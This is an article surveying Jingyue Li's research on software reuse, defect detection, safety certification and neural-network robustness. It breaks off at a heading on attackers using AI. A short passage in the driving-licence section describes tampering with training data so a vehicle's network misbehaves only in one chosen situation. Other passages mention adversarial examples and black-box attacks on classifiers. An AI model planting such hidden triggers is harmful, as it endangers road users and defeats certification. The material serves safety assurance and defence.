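# Jingyue Li: a career from reused software components to the security of AI-enabled systems

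## The doctorate on reused software components, 2001 to 2006

Jingyue Li is a professor in the Department of Computer Science at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). On the university page *Jingyue Li*, Li lists empirical software engineering, software security, software engineering and AI, and blockchain technologies as research interests. The interest in empirical software engineering goes back to Li's 2006 doctorate at NTNU, on how companies build software from parts that others wrote.

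Li came to the subject from industry, having worked at IBM as a software specialist in 2001 and 2002. Reidar Conradi supervised the doctorate at NTNU as part of INCO, a joint project with the University of Oslo. The Research Council of Norway's reason for the project was that software cost too much and failed too often. Researchers had proposed building systems in small increments or from components, but industry was using few validated methods or tools for either. INCO was meant to propose such methods, refine them and test them in companies and universities. Li took up one of the project's named topics, development with bought components. In 2005, while the main results were coming out, Li made a research visit to University College London.

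### Bought components and open ones

Component reuse means building a system partly from existing software. A company can reuse its own code (in-house reuse) or use off-the-shelf (OTS) components from outside. Vendors sell commercial OTS (COTS) components, usually without giving buyers full access to the source code. Anyone can read and change the code of open-source OTS components, but usually nobody has promised to help when it breaks.

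The difference is clearest when a component is faulty. A team can rarely repair a COTS component itself, so it reports the fault and waits for a vendor who has other customers and may lose interest in the product or go out of business. A team can fix an open-source component itself if it has people who understand the code and is willing to reapply its private changes to each new release. It also depends on the open-source community, which has no obligation to help.

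In *An Empirical Study on Off-the-Shelf Component Usage in Industrial Projects*, Li, Conradi and colleagues (2005) surveyed 115 projects in Norway, Italy and Germany to find out whether project managers actually choose components on these grounds. Of these projects, 71 used only COTS components, 39 used only open-source components and 5 used both. Both groups of users hoped for a shorter time to market, less development effort and access to the newest technology. The COTS users also expected good quality, technical support and a product that would follow the market trend, while the open-source users cared more about free ownership and being able to see the code.

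Projects with COTS components had more difficulty than open-source projects in estimating how much work selection would take, keeping up with changes to the customer's requirements, and controlling the components' negative effects on the system's security. At least the last two problems are to be expected when a team can neither alter nor inspect the code. Open-source users had more difficulty finding out whether the people behind a component had a good reputation for support. Volunteer projects often have nobody to answer that sort of question, as a vendor's sales department would.

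### How the evidence was gathered

Empirical software engineering is the study of how people build software and what results, using surveys, interviews, case studies and experiments. It is distinct from the larger effort to invent new methods and tools. Component-based development particularly needed such research. Torchiano and Morisio (2004), in *Overlooked Aspects of COTS-Based Development*, complained that studies of the subject often disagreed, left out details of the products and projects, and rested on unexamined assumptions.

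Li's doctoral work began with a small preliminary study of in-house reuse, followed by a small interview study in Norwegian companies. It then expanded to a large international survey and ended with a seminar with people from industry.

The structured interviews, in which everybody was asked the same prepared questions, covered 16 projects that had used COTS components. In *An Empirical Study on COTS Component Selection Process in Norwegian IT Companies*, Li, Bjørnson and colleagues aptly called the study exploratory. Interviews on this scale can turn up practices that textbooks leave out, but Li needed the survey to find out how common those practices were.

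The survey eventually covered 133 projects in the same three countries, where the researchers also worked. Li, Conradi and Odd Petter Slyngstad were at NTNU, Marco Torchiano and Maurizio Morisio at the Politecnico di Torino, and Christian Bunse at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany. Their names recur on nearly all the publications based on the data.

How far the results generalise depends on how the researchers chose the 133 projects. In stratified random sampling, researchers divide a population into groups, for instance by size, and draw at random within each group, so that small and large firms are both properly represented. This works for companies because lists of companies exist, but there is no comparable list of software projects that have used an OTS component. After drawing a company, the researchers had to take a project that it could offer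 them. Li therefore claimed, at best, a stratified-random sample of companies followed by a convenience sample of projects, which is made up of whatever projects are within reach.

If the 133 projects had been a true random draw, a share of around one half would have a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points either way. The second step was a convenience selection, so no such figure strictly applies. A manager who has to pick one project to talk about will also probably pick one that finished in decent shape and whose staff are still at the company, so abandoned projects will be scarce. Any finding that OTS components did little harm may therefore partly reflect which projects managers chose.

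### How companies chose components

The research literature of the time offered formal procedures for selecting a component. In a typical one, the team writes down its criteria, gives each a weight, scores every candidate and takes the one with the highest total. Li and colleagues concluded from the 16 Norwegian projects that a team could select components successfully without a formal process, a claim that a handful of good cases is enough to support. They also concluded that projects in different circumstances might select components differently. Li wrote the study of these projects with Bjørnson, Conradi and Vigdis By Kampenes, and the four also wrote a 2006 article in the journal *Empirical Software Engineering* on how COTS-based development processes varied across the Norwegian IT industry.

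*A State-of-the-Practice Survey of Off-the-Shelf Component-Based Development Processes* (Li, Torchiano and colleagues, 2006) found that teams, instead of scoring candidates, either used a component that somebody on the project already knew or searched the Internet for one. The project phase in which a team chose a component correlated significantly with how familiar its members already were with the candidates. This makes sense, since a team that already knows a suitable component can plan around it from the start without first having to find out what exists.

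The overall process was equally ordinary. Teams followed a familiar model, such as the waterfall model (requirements, design, coding and testing in sequence) or prototyping (build a rough version, show it, improve it), and added a few activities for the components. Li and colleagues' explanation was that projects had often settled on their process before anybody considered using an OTS component. They described the practice in seven scenarios and used these to discuss how a project might adapt its process and choose its components. This advice is more modest than a new development method, and probably easier to use, because it starts from the process a company already has.

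### Six theses put to the test

The sharpest use of the survey was to test somebody else's conclusions. Torchiano and Morisio had drawn six theses from seven structured interviews, and each of the six went against something that the field accepted or had never bothered to dispute. Seven interviews are very few. Li, Conradi and colleagues (2005), in *Validation of new theses on off-the-shelf component based development*, checked all six against the 133 projects. The data supported four:

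- Projects mainly used open-source components without modifying them. The freedom to change the code is the most obvious thing that sets such a component apart from a COTS component, and most teams left it alone.
- The code that teams wrote around their components mainly added functions. The usual picture had been of "glue code", whose only job is to make the parts fit together.
- Teams seldom used formal selection processes.
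- Users managed to get the changes they needed from vendors. The common assumption was that a buyer must take a COTS component as it comes.

The other two theses failed. One was that mismatches over standards were more frequent than architectural mismatches. A standards mismatch arises when a component departs from a published convention that the rest of the system relies on. An architectural mismatch is more fundamental and arises when two parts are built on incompatible assumptions, for example about which one controls the other or how data passes between them. The second failed thesis was that teams selected components mainly for their fit with the system's architecture and less for the completeness of their functions.

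Li and colleagues describe these two theses as both contradicted and unsupported, which are different findings. The data would contradict the claim that standards mismatches are more frequent than architectural ones only if architectural mismatches were at least as common, whereas the claim would be unsupported if no clear difference appeared. A cautious reading is that the survey gave no reason to believe either thesis and did not overturn the older view that architecture causes much of the trouble and function drives much of the choice.

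Torchiano and Morisio had proposed the theses and also co-authored the test, so they were reporting failures of their own ideas. This makes their report somewhat more credible, because researchers who check their own ideas can easily be lenient. The score of four out of six suggests that small interview studies are a good source of ideas, provided that somebody then checks them.

The first thesis on the list seems to conflict with the motives open-source users gave. They said they valued the openness of the code, but they seldom changed it. They may have valued access as insurance. A team may want to read the code when looking for a fault, or to be able to take over maintenance if the original developers lost interest, without wanting to maintain a private version. The survey results are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it.

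### Which precautions went with fewer problems

The largest article from the survey was *A State-of-the-Practice Survey of Risk Management*, published in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* two years after the doctorate. Li, Slyngstad and colleagues (2008) asked which risk-management activities each project had carried out and which typical problems it had run into, then looked for correlations between the two.

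OTS components did not usually harm the quality of the finished system, contrary to what many expected. However, projects still underestimated the effort needed to integrate the components, and debugging was inefficient. Much of the work of integration is finding out what a component really does, which a team cannot estimate well before it has begun. A fault may lie in the team's own code, in the component, or in a mismatch between the two, and the team usually cannot look inside a COTS component to rule out any of these.

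Four activities looked promising as ways to reduce risk. Projects could put more effort into learning the components. They could integrate the unfamiliar ones first, so that unexpected problems appeared while there was still time to deal with them. They could evaluate the quality of the candidates thoroughly before choosing, and they could regularly check whether the provider could still give support. Li and colleagues put forward five hypotheses about these activities for later studies to test.

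They were right to stop there, because a survey of finished projects can show that two things occurred together without one having caused the other. In an invented example, experienced teams evaluate their components thoroughly in 80% of projects and have integration trouble in 20%, while inexperienced teams evaluate thoroughly in 20% of projects and have trouble in 60%. The evaluation has no effect. In a sample with equal numbers of both kinds of team, trouble will still occur in 28% of the projects with thorough evaluation and 52% of the others. Evaluation appears to nearly halve the risk, but the whole difference comes from experience.

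Cause and effect can also run the other way, because a project that is running smoothly has more time to monitor its vendors than one in crisis. People who describe a project after it has ended know how it turned out, which may lead them to remember successful projects as having started more carefully than failed ones. Some correlations also appear by chance. If researchers compare ten activities with ten problems, they test a hundred correlations, and about five will pass the usual 5% test of significance even if none of them is real.

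To show cause, a researcher would ideally assign projects at random to use a precaution or go without it, but few companies would let an outsider do that to work they are being paid for. Following projects from their first day would help with memory and the order of events, but not with the problem of experience. Li and colleagues said later work would have to investigate project, cultural and human-social factors. In the meantime, a project manager could reasonably adopt the four activities because they are cheap and each has a plausible mechanism behind it.

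### What came out of the data afterwards

Besides survey research, Li published a case study in 2006 with Axel Anders Kvale and Conradi on using aspect-oriented programming to make COTS-based systems easier to change. This technique lets developers keep the code for a concern in one place instead of scattering it across a program. If the code that interacts with a component is in one place, developers can replace the component by changing the system only there.

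Papers based on the survey data continued to appear for some years. At the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2006, Li and the five European collaborators presented a study of decision-making in component-based projects. Li's publication list at NTNU also includes a 2008 study of open-source components in the Chinese software industry, written with Weibing Chen, Conradi and others, which extended the subject beyond the survey's three countries. Claudia Ayala led a 2011 interview study that returned to how practitioners select third-party software.

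The most convenient summary of this work for practitioners is *Development with Off-The-Shelf Components* (Li, Conradi and colleagues, 2009), an article in the magazine *IEEE Software*. It condenses the research into ten facts about the gap between academic theory and industrial practice in how teams select and integrate components. The earlier results suggest that this gap does not mean industry was behind, since some teams that skipped the formal selection procedures still chose well.

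## Software defects and safety certification, 2006 to 2016

Li's NTNU page lists no post between the doctorate in 2006 and a job at the assurance company DNV that began in 2010. Li was probably still at NTNU for most of that time. A 2007 conference paper lists Li at the university's computer science department, and Reidar Conradi, Li's doctoral supervisor, co-wrote most of Li's publications from those years. Li's research shifted from how teams choose components to the faults that later turn up in software.

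### Open-source components in China

Li and Conradi worked with four researchers from Beijing University of Technology to repeat in China their European survey of 133 projects, adding questions on open-source software and outsourcing. In *Some lessons learned in conducting software engineering surveys in China*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2008) report many difficulties, including with sampling and contacting respondents, and workable solutions to most of them.

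For the open-source part, Chen, Li and colleagues collected data on 47 finished projects in 43 companies. They presented the results in 2007 and published a journal version in 2008. About 84% of the open-source components needed bug fixes or other changes to their code. This is surprising because most teams in the European survey left such components unmodified. Part of the gap may come from what the researchers counted, since the Chinese figure is a share of components and includes bug fixes, which a team may not consider modifications. Chinese teams may also have picked rougher components. They usually found candidates with a web search engine and chose between them based on local expertise and fit with their requirements.

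The teams rarely relied on the open-source community for support, and few participated in it closely, although most developers thought that doing so was important. Their limited participation probably created extra work, because private fixes had to be reapplied to each new release.

### Defects in a reused framework

Earlier studies had often found that reused software has fewer defects for its size than new software. The usual explanation was that fixes accumulate as code is used. In *A case study comparing defect profiles of a reused framework*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2009) looked for the actual causes at StatoilHydro, the Norwegian oil and gas producer. Anita Gupta's doctoral thesis, *The Profile of Software Changes in Reused vs. Non-Reused Industrial Software Systems* (2009), describes the setting. StatoilHydro had written a set of shared Java classes called the Java Enterprise Framework,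 and two of its applications, Digital Cargo Files and Shipment and Allocation, used the framework without modification.

The researchers reviewed all the trouble reports for the framework and the two applications. They sorted the defects using IBM's Orthogonal Defect Classification, which ties each type of defect to a stage of development, so that a large number of one type points to the stage that needs attention. Some defects in a trial run fitted none of the types, so the researchers added one type for user interfaces and one for data. They then analysed the root causes.

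The framework's defect density (defects relative to the amount of code) was much lower than that of one application but slightly higher than that of the other. The densities of the most severe defects were similar, but the framework had a lower density of functional defects (faults in what the software is supposed to do). Gupta and colleagues attributed this to stable and clearly defined requirements, better design, reluctance to change the code and solid testing.

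They also warned that a framework and an application are different kinds of software. For example, an application contains more of the company's business rules, which alone could give it more functional defects. One framework and two applications are too few to separate these explanations. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because code that several applications run is used more, so more of its defects are found. The result on severe defects is the most worrying for a company deciding whether to share code, since a severe defect in a framework can reach every application built on it.

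In 2010, Li published a paper on what drives the cost of fixing faults in two companies, and another on software quality in a company that moved from a plan-driven process to Scrum, a method of working in short fixed cycles. In a 2012 article in *IEEE Software*, Li suggested ways to get more out of the systems companies use to record defects.

### Searching for copies of a known bug

When programmers reuse code by copying it rather than through a shared framework, they copy its faults too, and fixing one copy leaves the others unchanged. Li made a research visit to the University of Washington in 2009 and later wrote a tool to address this problem, CBCD ("cloned buggy code detector"), with Michael Ernst, a computer scientist there.

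Li and Ernst (2012), in *CBCD*, first measured how common duplicated bugs were. In a large industrial product line, about 4% of the bugs occurred in more than one product or file. They also found 282 duplicated bugs in the Linux kernel, 33 in the version-control system Git and 33 in the database PostgreSQL. Not all duplicates come from copying, because two developers can independently make the same mistake, such as misusing a component in the same way. The counts are, if anything, too low, because unnoticed duplicates are hard to count.

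Suppose that a programmer writes three lines of C that copy incoming data into a buffer of 16 bytes:

```
len = read_length(packet);
buf = malloc(16);
memcpy(buf, packet->data, len);
```

Nothing checks that the length is at most 16, so a longer packet overwrites whatever comes next in memory. Elsewhere in the system, a colleague has pasted the same lines, renamed the variables and added a counter:

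```
n = read_length(msg);
dst = malloc(16);
received = received + 1;
memcpy(dst, msg->data, n);
```

Searching for the text of the first version will not find the second. CBCD compares how the statements depend on each other instead. In outline, the search goes like this:

1. The tool turns the system's code into a program dependence graph. The statements are the nodes. An arrow joins two of them if one uses a value that the other produces (a data dependence) or if one decides whether the other runs (a control dependence). As *A systematic literature review on source code similarity measurement and clone detection* (2023) explains, such a graph captures some of the program's meaning as well as its syntax.
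2. A developer supplies the buggy lines, and the tool works out the small graph that belongs to them. In the example, arrows run from the first two lines to the third, which needs both the length and the buffer.
3. The tool looks for the same pattern of nodes and arrows elsewhere in the system, a match known as a subgraph isomorphism. The new variable names make no difference. Neither does the counter, since none of the other three lines depends on it.
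4. The developer inspects the matches and fixes those that really contain the bug.

The third step is the hardest because finding one graph inside another is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast in every case. Li and Ernst used four optimisations to make it practical. Such a search can, for example, skip any function that lacks a type of statement found in the bug.

They tested the tool by searching for known copies of bugs in Linux, Git and PostgreSQL and comparing the results with those of four existing clone detectors. Simian compares text, CCFinder compares tokens (the words and symbols of the programming language), and Deckard and CloneDR compare syntax trees. CBCD was fast on a large system and more precise than the other four, meaning that a larger share of its matches were correct. The comparison somewhat favours CBCD because general clone detectors are designed to map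 all the duplicated code in a system and often ignore short fragments, and a bug may be only three lines long.

*Code Clone Matching* (2020), which presents a different search tool, cites a build time of 32 minutes for the graph of a 170,000-line part of the Linux kernel. If the time grows in proportion to the amount of code, 1.7 million lines would take more than five hours. The tool needs to build the graph only once for many searches, so it suits a team with a long list of bugs better than a developer who wants a quick answer.

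Matching by structure also has limits. If a programmer copies the data with a loop instead of `memcpy`, the same mistake can produce a graph of a different shape, which the search would probably miss. When the defect is a missing check, a plain subgraph search could also report code that has already been fixed. If somebody corrects the second version by testing the length first, it still contains the same three statements with the same arrows between them.

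### Certification at DNV

By the time the CBCD paper came out, Li had returned to industry, working as a principal researcher at DNV Research and Innovation from 2010 to 2016. DNV is a Norwegian company that certifies that ships, offshore installations and industrial systems meet technical and safety rules. It became DNV GL in 2013, when it merged with its German counterpart, Germanischer Lloyd. Li published fewer papers in these years, perhaps because much of a certifier's work involves clients' confidential designs. A 2015 paper covered tools for managing information about the interfaces between systems in the maritime and oil and gas industries.

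A certifier has to judge software written by others, using evidence that others provide. Under prescriptive certification, a standard lists what the developer must do. IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electronic and programmable systems, largely works this way. Its third part, on software, recommends techniques according to how much risk the system has to control, and a developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission.

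Goal-based certification specifies what must be true of the finished system, for example that a valve closes whenever the pressure passes a limit. The developer must show this with a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence.

Lists of techniques are easier to check and apply equally to all suppliers, but a developer can use every technique listed and still deliver a dangerous system. A safety case addresses the danger directly, but its quality depends heavily on who writes and reads it, and two competent assessors may disagree about the same argument.

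In a 2011 paper with Erik Stensrud, Torbjørn Skramstad and Jing Xie, Li proposed combining prescriptive and goal-based certification. Products must still satisfy the existing prescriptive standards, so a certifier cannot simply switch to goals. The four researchers converted all the prescriptive elements in the software part of IEC 61508 into safety-case patterns, which are argument templates that a certifier can reuse across products.

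For instance, the tests a rule requires at extreme input values might become evidence for the claim that the software handles every pressure reading correctly. An assessor can then see what the tests are for and will notice any claim that lacks evidence. This is a sensible way to make an old standard more transparent. A trial with real assessors would be needed to find out whether they make better decisions with it, and developers could still fill in the templates as mechanically as they once ticked off the list.

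From 2011 to 2013, Li was also a key scientist in a European Space Agency project on model-based testing of spacecraft control software. In model-based testing, engineers write a model of how the software should behave, and a program usually derives test cases from it. These tests tend to be more systematic than tests people devise one at a time, but they still cover only some of the situations the software might encounter.

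### Model checking of industrial controllers

Model checking covers every case within a model. In *Automatic Translation of FBD-PLC-programs to NuSMV*, Li, Qeriqi and colleagues (2016) applied it to programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that operate valves, motors and relays. Such a controller repeatedly reads its sensors, computes the outputs and sends them to the equipment, in a cycle that typically takes a few milliseconds. Engineers can draw its program as a function block diagram, in which lines connect the inputs to logic gates and the gates to the outputs.

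NuSMV, an existing model checker, cannot read these diagrams, so someone had to rewrite each program in NuSMV's language. This took time and specialist knowledge and risked mistakes. Altin Qeriqi, a master's student at the University of Oslo, built a compiler to do it. The project was a collaboration with DNV GL, which wanted to pilot model checking in its certification work, and Li listed both DNV GL and NTNU as his affiliations on the paper. Similar compilers already existed, but Li and colleagues wrote a new one because a certifier needs a tool simple enough for people to verify, since an unreliable one could make the certification misleading.

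Their smallest example is a program with three inputs, whose output should be true if *a* is true or if *b* and *c* are both true. The specification is a truth table that gives the correct output for each of the eight combinations of inputs. The compiler writes the program and the table into one NuSMV model, along with a formula that requires their outputs to agree at all times. NuSMV then examines every state the model can reach. If the outputs disagree in any state, it produces a sequence of steps that leads to the disagreement.

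A successful check guarantees that the model never violates the specification, which ordinary testing cannot do for a program of realistic size. The guarantee does not cover broken sensors or faulty controllers. It also depends on a correct translation, which the researchers did not prove but tested by reviewing the translations of a set of hand-made programs. A mistake in the specification is worse, because a program that contains the same mistake will pass the NuSMV check. Li and colleagues asked how anyone could know that a big truth table was free of errors.

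The main trial used part of the Falcon system, which protects electrical switchgear from electric arcs. The compiler translated the program correctly in about 100 milliseconds, and NuSMV confirmed that the program met its specification. Larger programs took longer to compile because the truth tables double in length with every extra input. With 17 inputs, a table has 131,072 rows, and the compiler spent about 87% of its time building it. When the researchers replaced the tables with logical formulas, compilation time grew only in proportion to the number of inputs. The compiler needed about a minute for 10,000 inputs, and NuSMV checked programs with up to 4,000 inputs in roughly six seconds or less.

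These larger programs were artificial, and the compiler generated their specifications from the programs themselves, so the checks were bound to succeed. The figures are evidence about speed, not about the method's ability to catch mistakes.

Li and colleagues called the compiler a proof of concept. It handled only true-or-false values and logic gates. It did not support function blocks, such as timers and counters, which keep information from one cycle of a controller program to the next. Without function blocks, the output depends only on the current inputs, and a simpler tool that compares two logical formulas would be enough. Model checking is worth the extra effort mainly when earlier events matter, as with an alarm that has to keep sounding until somebody resets it.

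## Testing neural networks in safety-critical systems, 2016 to 2025

Li's job at DNV ended in 2016. Back at NTNU, Li turned to systems that are harder to certify than industrial controllers because a trained neural network produces part of their behaviour. Li's university page has no date for the return or the promotion to professor. An undated NTNU staff page, *Nektaria Kaloudi*, lists Li as an associate professor while Kaloudi was a doctoral student, so the promotion came after Kaloudi started the doctorate.

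Four projects supported the new work. SafeCOP (2016 to 2019), an EU project, concerned cyber-physical systems that cooperate over wireless links. In a cyber-physical system, software senses and controls physical equipment, such as a car or a ship. The Research Council of Norway financed SAREPTA (2017 to 2020), which dealt with autonomous and remotely controlled industrial transport. Li was a key scientist in both. From 2017 to 2020, Li also led two NTNU projects: SecureCyber, on safety and security risks in cyber-physical systems, and CyberSmart, on smart cities.

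Two doctoral students did much of the research. Jin Zhang, whose project NTNU shared with the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), studied how robust neural networks are to disturbed inputs. Nektaria Kaloudi, whom Li supervised with Sokratis Katsikas and Stig Ole Johnsen, studied how attackers could use AI. Others in the group used neural networks as tools. Zhe Li, for instance, used them to predict machinery failures.

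### Why a learned controller is hard to certify

In ordinary safety assurance, an engineer identifies a danger, such as excess pressure in a tank, and writes a requirement that a valve must open above a certain pressure. A programmer turns the requirement into code, and a tester checks the code. If the valve stays shut, someone can trace the failure back through these steps to the mistake.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a large set of examples. Engineers choose the examples and the layout of the network, but nobody writes a rule for recognising a pedestrian. If the network misses a person pushing a bicycle, engineers can't fix it by correcting a faulty line of code. They have to change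 the data or the training, which can alter the network's behaviour in situations it used to handle well.

Testing is also weaker for neural networks than for ordinary code. A computer can check every row of a small controller's truth table, but a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits. With ordinary code, a tester can often let one input stand for many, because the program sends them all down the same branch. This is risky with a neural network, because a very small change to an image can turn a right answer into a wrong one. An input deliberately altered to cause such a mistake is called an adversarial example. Robustness is a network's ability to keep giving correct outputs when something such as an attacker or bad weather disturbs its inputs. A network can be very accurate on clean test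 data without being robust.

### A driving test for software

Li, Zhang and Kaloudi (2018), in *Could We Issue Driving Licenses to Autonomous Vehicles?*, compared certifying an autonomous vehicle to licensing a taxi driver. Passengers trust that a taxi driver's licence implies enough training and good mental and physical health, so they do not ask how the driver makes decisions. Technical standards cover the car, while police and driving schools deal separately with the driver. In a fully autonomous car the driver is part of the product, so Li and colleagues wanted certification to cover the driver as well. Their short position paper appeared in the proceedings of the SAFECOMP 2018 workshops on computer safety in Västerås, Sweden.

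The first check Li and colleagues proposed was whether the training data covered everything a driving school teaches. At the time, companies measured safety partly by how many miles a car drove between human interventions. The researchers objected that this figure may not hold in another country. For example, dotted lines between lanes are white in Sweden and yellow in Norway, so a car trained on Swedish roads might make mistakes in Norway. They also asked whether a change in the traffic rules would mean "another billion miles of road testing".

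The second check, for "mental health", was whether anyone had tampered with the decision-making software, for instance through the training data, so that the car drove normally except in one chosen situation. The third, for "physical health", was whether the car stayed safe when a sensor or actuator failed. Engineers usually work out what each failure would lead to, but this is difficult when nobody can predict how a wrong sensor reading will change a network's output. Li and colleagues proposed including the evidence from all three checks in the safety case required by ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard.

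The University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* had already reported in 2015 that Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle wanted self-driving cars to pass a licensing test. They noted that most tests for people cover vision, knowledge of the rules and motor skills. Li's group also considered the training data and the possibility of sabotage, which ordinary driving tests don't need to cover.

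The analogy helps more with deciding what to examine than with deciding how much examination is enough. A driving test can be short because the examiner assumes a great deal about people. Li and colleagues gave the example of a driver who notices that the car is taking longer to stop, concludes that the road is slippery and slows down. No licence test checks for this ability, because we regard it as human nature. Testers would have to check software for every ability of this kind, and nobody has a complete list.

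Li and colleagues described the "mental health" check as a search for malicious code, but tampered training data may leave none to find, since the bad behaviour is spread through the same weights as the good behaviour. A digital fingerprint of the weights would show whether somebody had changed them after approval, but not whether the training data were bad before then.

### What the research offered by 2018

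To find out which methods already existed, Zhang and Li next carried out a systematic literature review, *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), finding and selecting studies by a procedure stated in advance. They searched six digital libraries for work from January 2011 to November 2018 and found 950 papers after removing duplicates. They narrowed these to 254 by title and keywords, to 105 by abstract, and to 27 by reading introductions and conclusions. They then found another 56 through the references in those papers, for a total of 83.

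Two thirds of the 83 papers in the final set came from reference lists rather than the search itself, probably because of the search terms. These combined deep learning with applications such as self-driving cars and smart grids, but 59 of the papers had no particular application. Researchers who test image classifiers, for example, have little reason to write "cyber-physical system" in an abstract. Checking reference lists recovered much of what the search missed, although this method favours work cited by the first 27 papers. Zhang and Li also kept 25 preprints, despite a rule against papers without peer review, because they considered the field too young to ignore early work.

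Four papers contained only general ideas. Zhang and Li sorted the other 79 by their main goal:

| Goal | Papers | Typical approach |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 17 | Detect adversarial examples, or train the network on them |
| Resilience to failures | 11 | Introduce hardware or software faults and follow how the errors spread |
| Complete testing | 7 | Measure how many neurons or driving scenarios the tests exercise |
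| Safety properties | 13 | Prove that the output can never enter a dangerous region |
| Interpretability | 31 | Explain a single decision, or the network as a whole |

The proofs come closest to the model checking that Li had worked on for DNV. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2*x* − *y*), where *x* and *y* both lie between 0 and 1. Then 2*x* − *y* lies between −1 and 2, so the output lies between 0 and 2. If only outputs above 3 are dangerous, this calculation proves the neuron safe for every possible input.

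Larger networks are harder to verify. Suppose two neurons both output *x*, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0, but calculating with ranges alone gives anything from −1 to 1, because it treats the two outputs as independent. Such errors build up from layer to layer until the method can no longer show that a safe network is safe. An exact method can avoid them by considering separately the cases where a neuron outputs zero and where it outputs a positive number, but 300 neurons can then produce up to 2^300 combinations. One tool in the review could handle only three layers and 64 inputs. Another, Reluplex, verified safety properties of a network built for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system.

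### Gaps against the safety standard

Zhang and Li then compared the methods with the software part of IEC 61508, the safety standard that Li had converted into safety-case patterns at DNV. They thought the standard could not be applied to neural networks as it stood, because it did not recommend AI techniques. They thought its main testing and verification activities still made sense, but that most needed new methods. To assess the progress of research, they matched papers to nine properties that the standard requires, such as correctness and fault tolerance, across four phases of development.

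No paper dealt with whether a network's design covered all the safety requirements, or with common cause failure, in which a single event disables several parts at once. The second gap is serious because engineers often rely on duplicate parts. If three networks vote and each is wrong on 1% of images, two or more will be wrong together on only about 0.03% of images, provided their mistakes are independent. But if a dirty camera misleads all three on 0.5% of images, voting cannot bring the error rate below 0.5%, however many networks the engineers add. Some test tools, such as DeepXplore, also miss shared mistakes because they look for inputs on which several networks disagree.

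Interpretability was the most popular topic, with 31 papers. Zhang and Li called it a crucial need in safety-critical applications, but judged that explanations of individual decisions and pictures of a network's inner layers were "not meaningful for safety assurance". By their classification, that leaves only six papers, on the internal logic of a whole network. The judgement is harsh but mostly right for certification. An explanation of why a car braked may help an engineer find a fault, but a certifier needs to know how the car will behave in situations that have not happened yet.

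The review now describes an early stage of the field, and standards have changed most since then. A 2019 specification for driving functions, which Zhang and Li expected to help only with lower levels of automation, became the full standard ISO 21448 in 2022 and now covers fully autonomous cars. In 2024, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 addressed AI in safety functions generally, and ISO/PAS 8800 addressed AI in road vehicles. Verification tools can now handle networks with well over 64 inputs, including some that classify whole images. However, their proofs usually cover only small disturbances of one given image, which falls far short of proving that a car will recognise pedestrians.

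### Robustness against what?

Zhang and Li ended the review with a plan to explain why one network is more robust than another. Developers commonly make a network more robust by adding disturbed examples to its training data. *Integrated safety and security analysis of cyber-physical systems*, DTU RiskLab's description of Zhang's doctoral project, reports that the improvement varies with the type of disturbance. Training on blurred images, for example, might help greatly with blur and hardly at all with snow. A single robustness score can therefore mislead a buyer whose vehicles will meet a different mix of conditions from the test.

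Errors also differ in how much they matter. A car that mistakes a lorry for a bus will probably still keep its distance, but one that misses a pedestrian may kill somebody. In 2021, Zhang, J. Robert Taylor, Igor Kozine and Li presented a method for analysing how a network's robustness affects the safety of the whole vehicle. Certification requires this link because safety standards set limits on harm rather than on classification errors.

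In 2022, Kim André Brunstad Midtlid, Johannes Åsheim and Li published a black-box attack on image classifiers, a type of attack that does not require access to a network's internal workings. A manufacturer therefore cannot protect a network from such attacks just by keeping its weights secret.

### Choosing a network while the system runs

Tests before release cannot cover every situation, so Zhang's thesis, *Evaluating Artificial Neural Network Robustness for Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), also dealt with robustness in operation. In a laboratory, a program can count a network's mistakes because someone has labelled what each image shows, but a car on the road has no such labels. If it carries several networks, or several versions of one, it needs another way to determine which performs best in conditions such as fog.

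The last of the thesis's four papers, which Zhang and Li wrote with Zhirong Yang and published in final form in 2025, tested whether changes in a network's outputs could take the place of the missing labels. The idea is that a robust network's outputs should keep roughly the same statistical pattern when conditions change. In outline, the procedure has three steps:

1. Record the pattern of each network's outputs under normal conditions.
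2. Measure how far the pattern has moved on the new, unlabelled data.
3. Rank the networks by this distance and switch to the one that has moved least.

There are many ways to measure the distance between two sets of confidence values. In an invented example, two networks each classify four images in clear weather with confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. In fog, network A's confidences fall to 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, and network B's to 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which the values have to move to turn one set into the other, which is 0.1 for A and 0.35 for B. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is 0.5 for A and 1 for B. A does better on both measures. The measures can disagree in other cases, because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the two sets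 no longer overlap and does not increase if they move further apart.

Zhang, Li and Yang compared five such measures on 20 networks from RobustBench, a public collection for comparing robustness. Ten were trained on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes), five on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and five on ImageNet (larger photographs). The researchers corrupted the images in various ways and to various degrees to imitate changes in the real world. The Wasserstein distance worked best for ranking the networks on both CIFAR sets, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic worked best on ImageNet. Maximum mean discrepancy was a reliable second choice.

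This result is useful for anybody who has to choose between networks without labels, but the best measure differs between systems, so an operator first needs a trial with labelled data to find out which one to use. Five networks are also few for a ranking, since they give only ten pairs to compare.

A more basic problem is that stable outputs can be wrong. Suppose fog makes a network call every cat a dog and every dog a cat, with the same confidence as before. If the two animals are equally common, the overall pattern of outputs does not change, although all of those answers are now wrong. A ranking also only compares the networks with each other. The best one on board may still be too poor to drive with, so a vehicle would need a separate rule for when to slow down or stop.

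### Attackers who use AI

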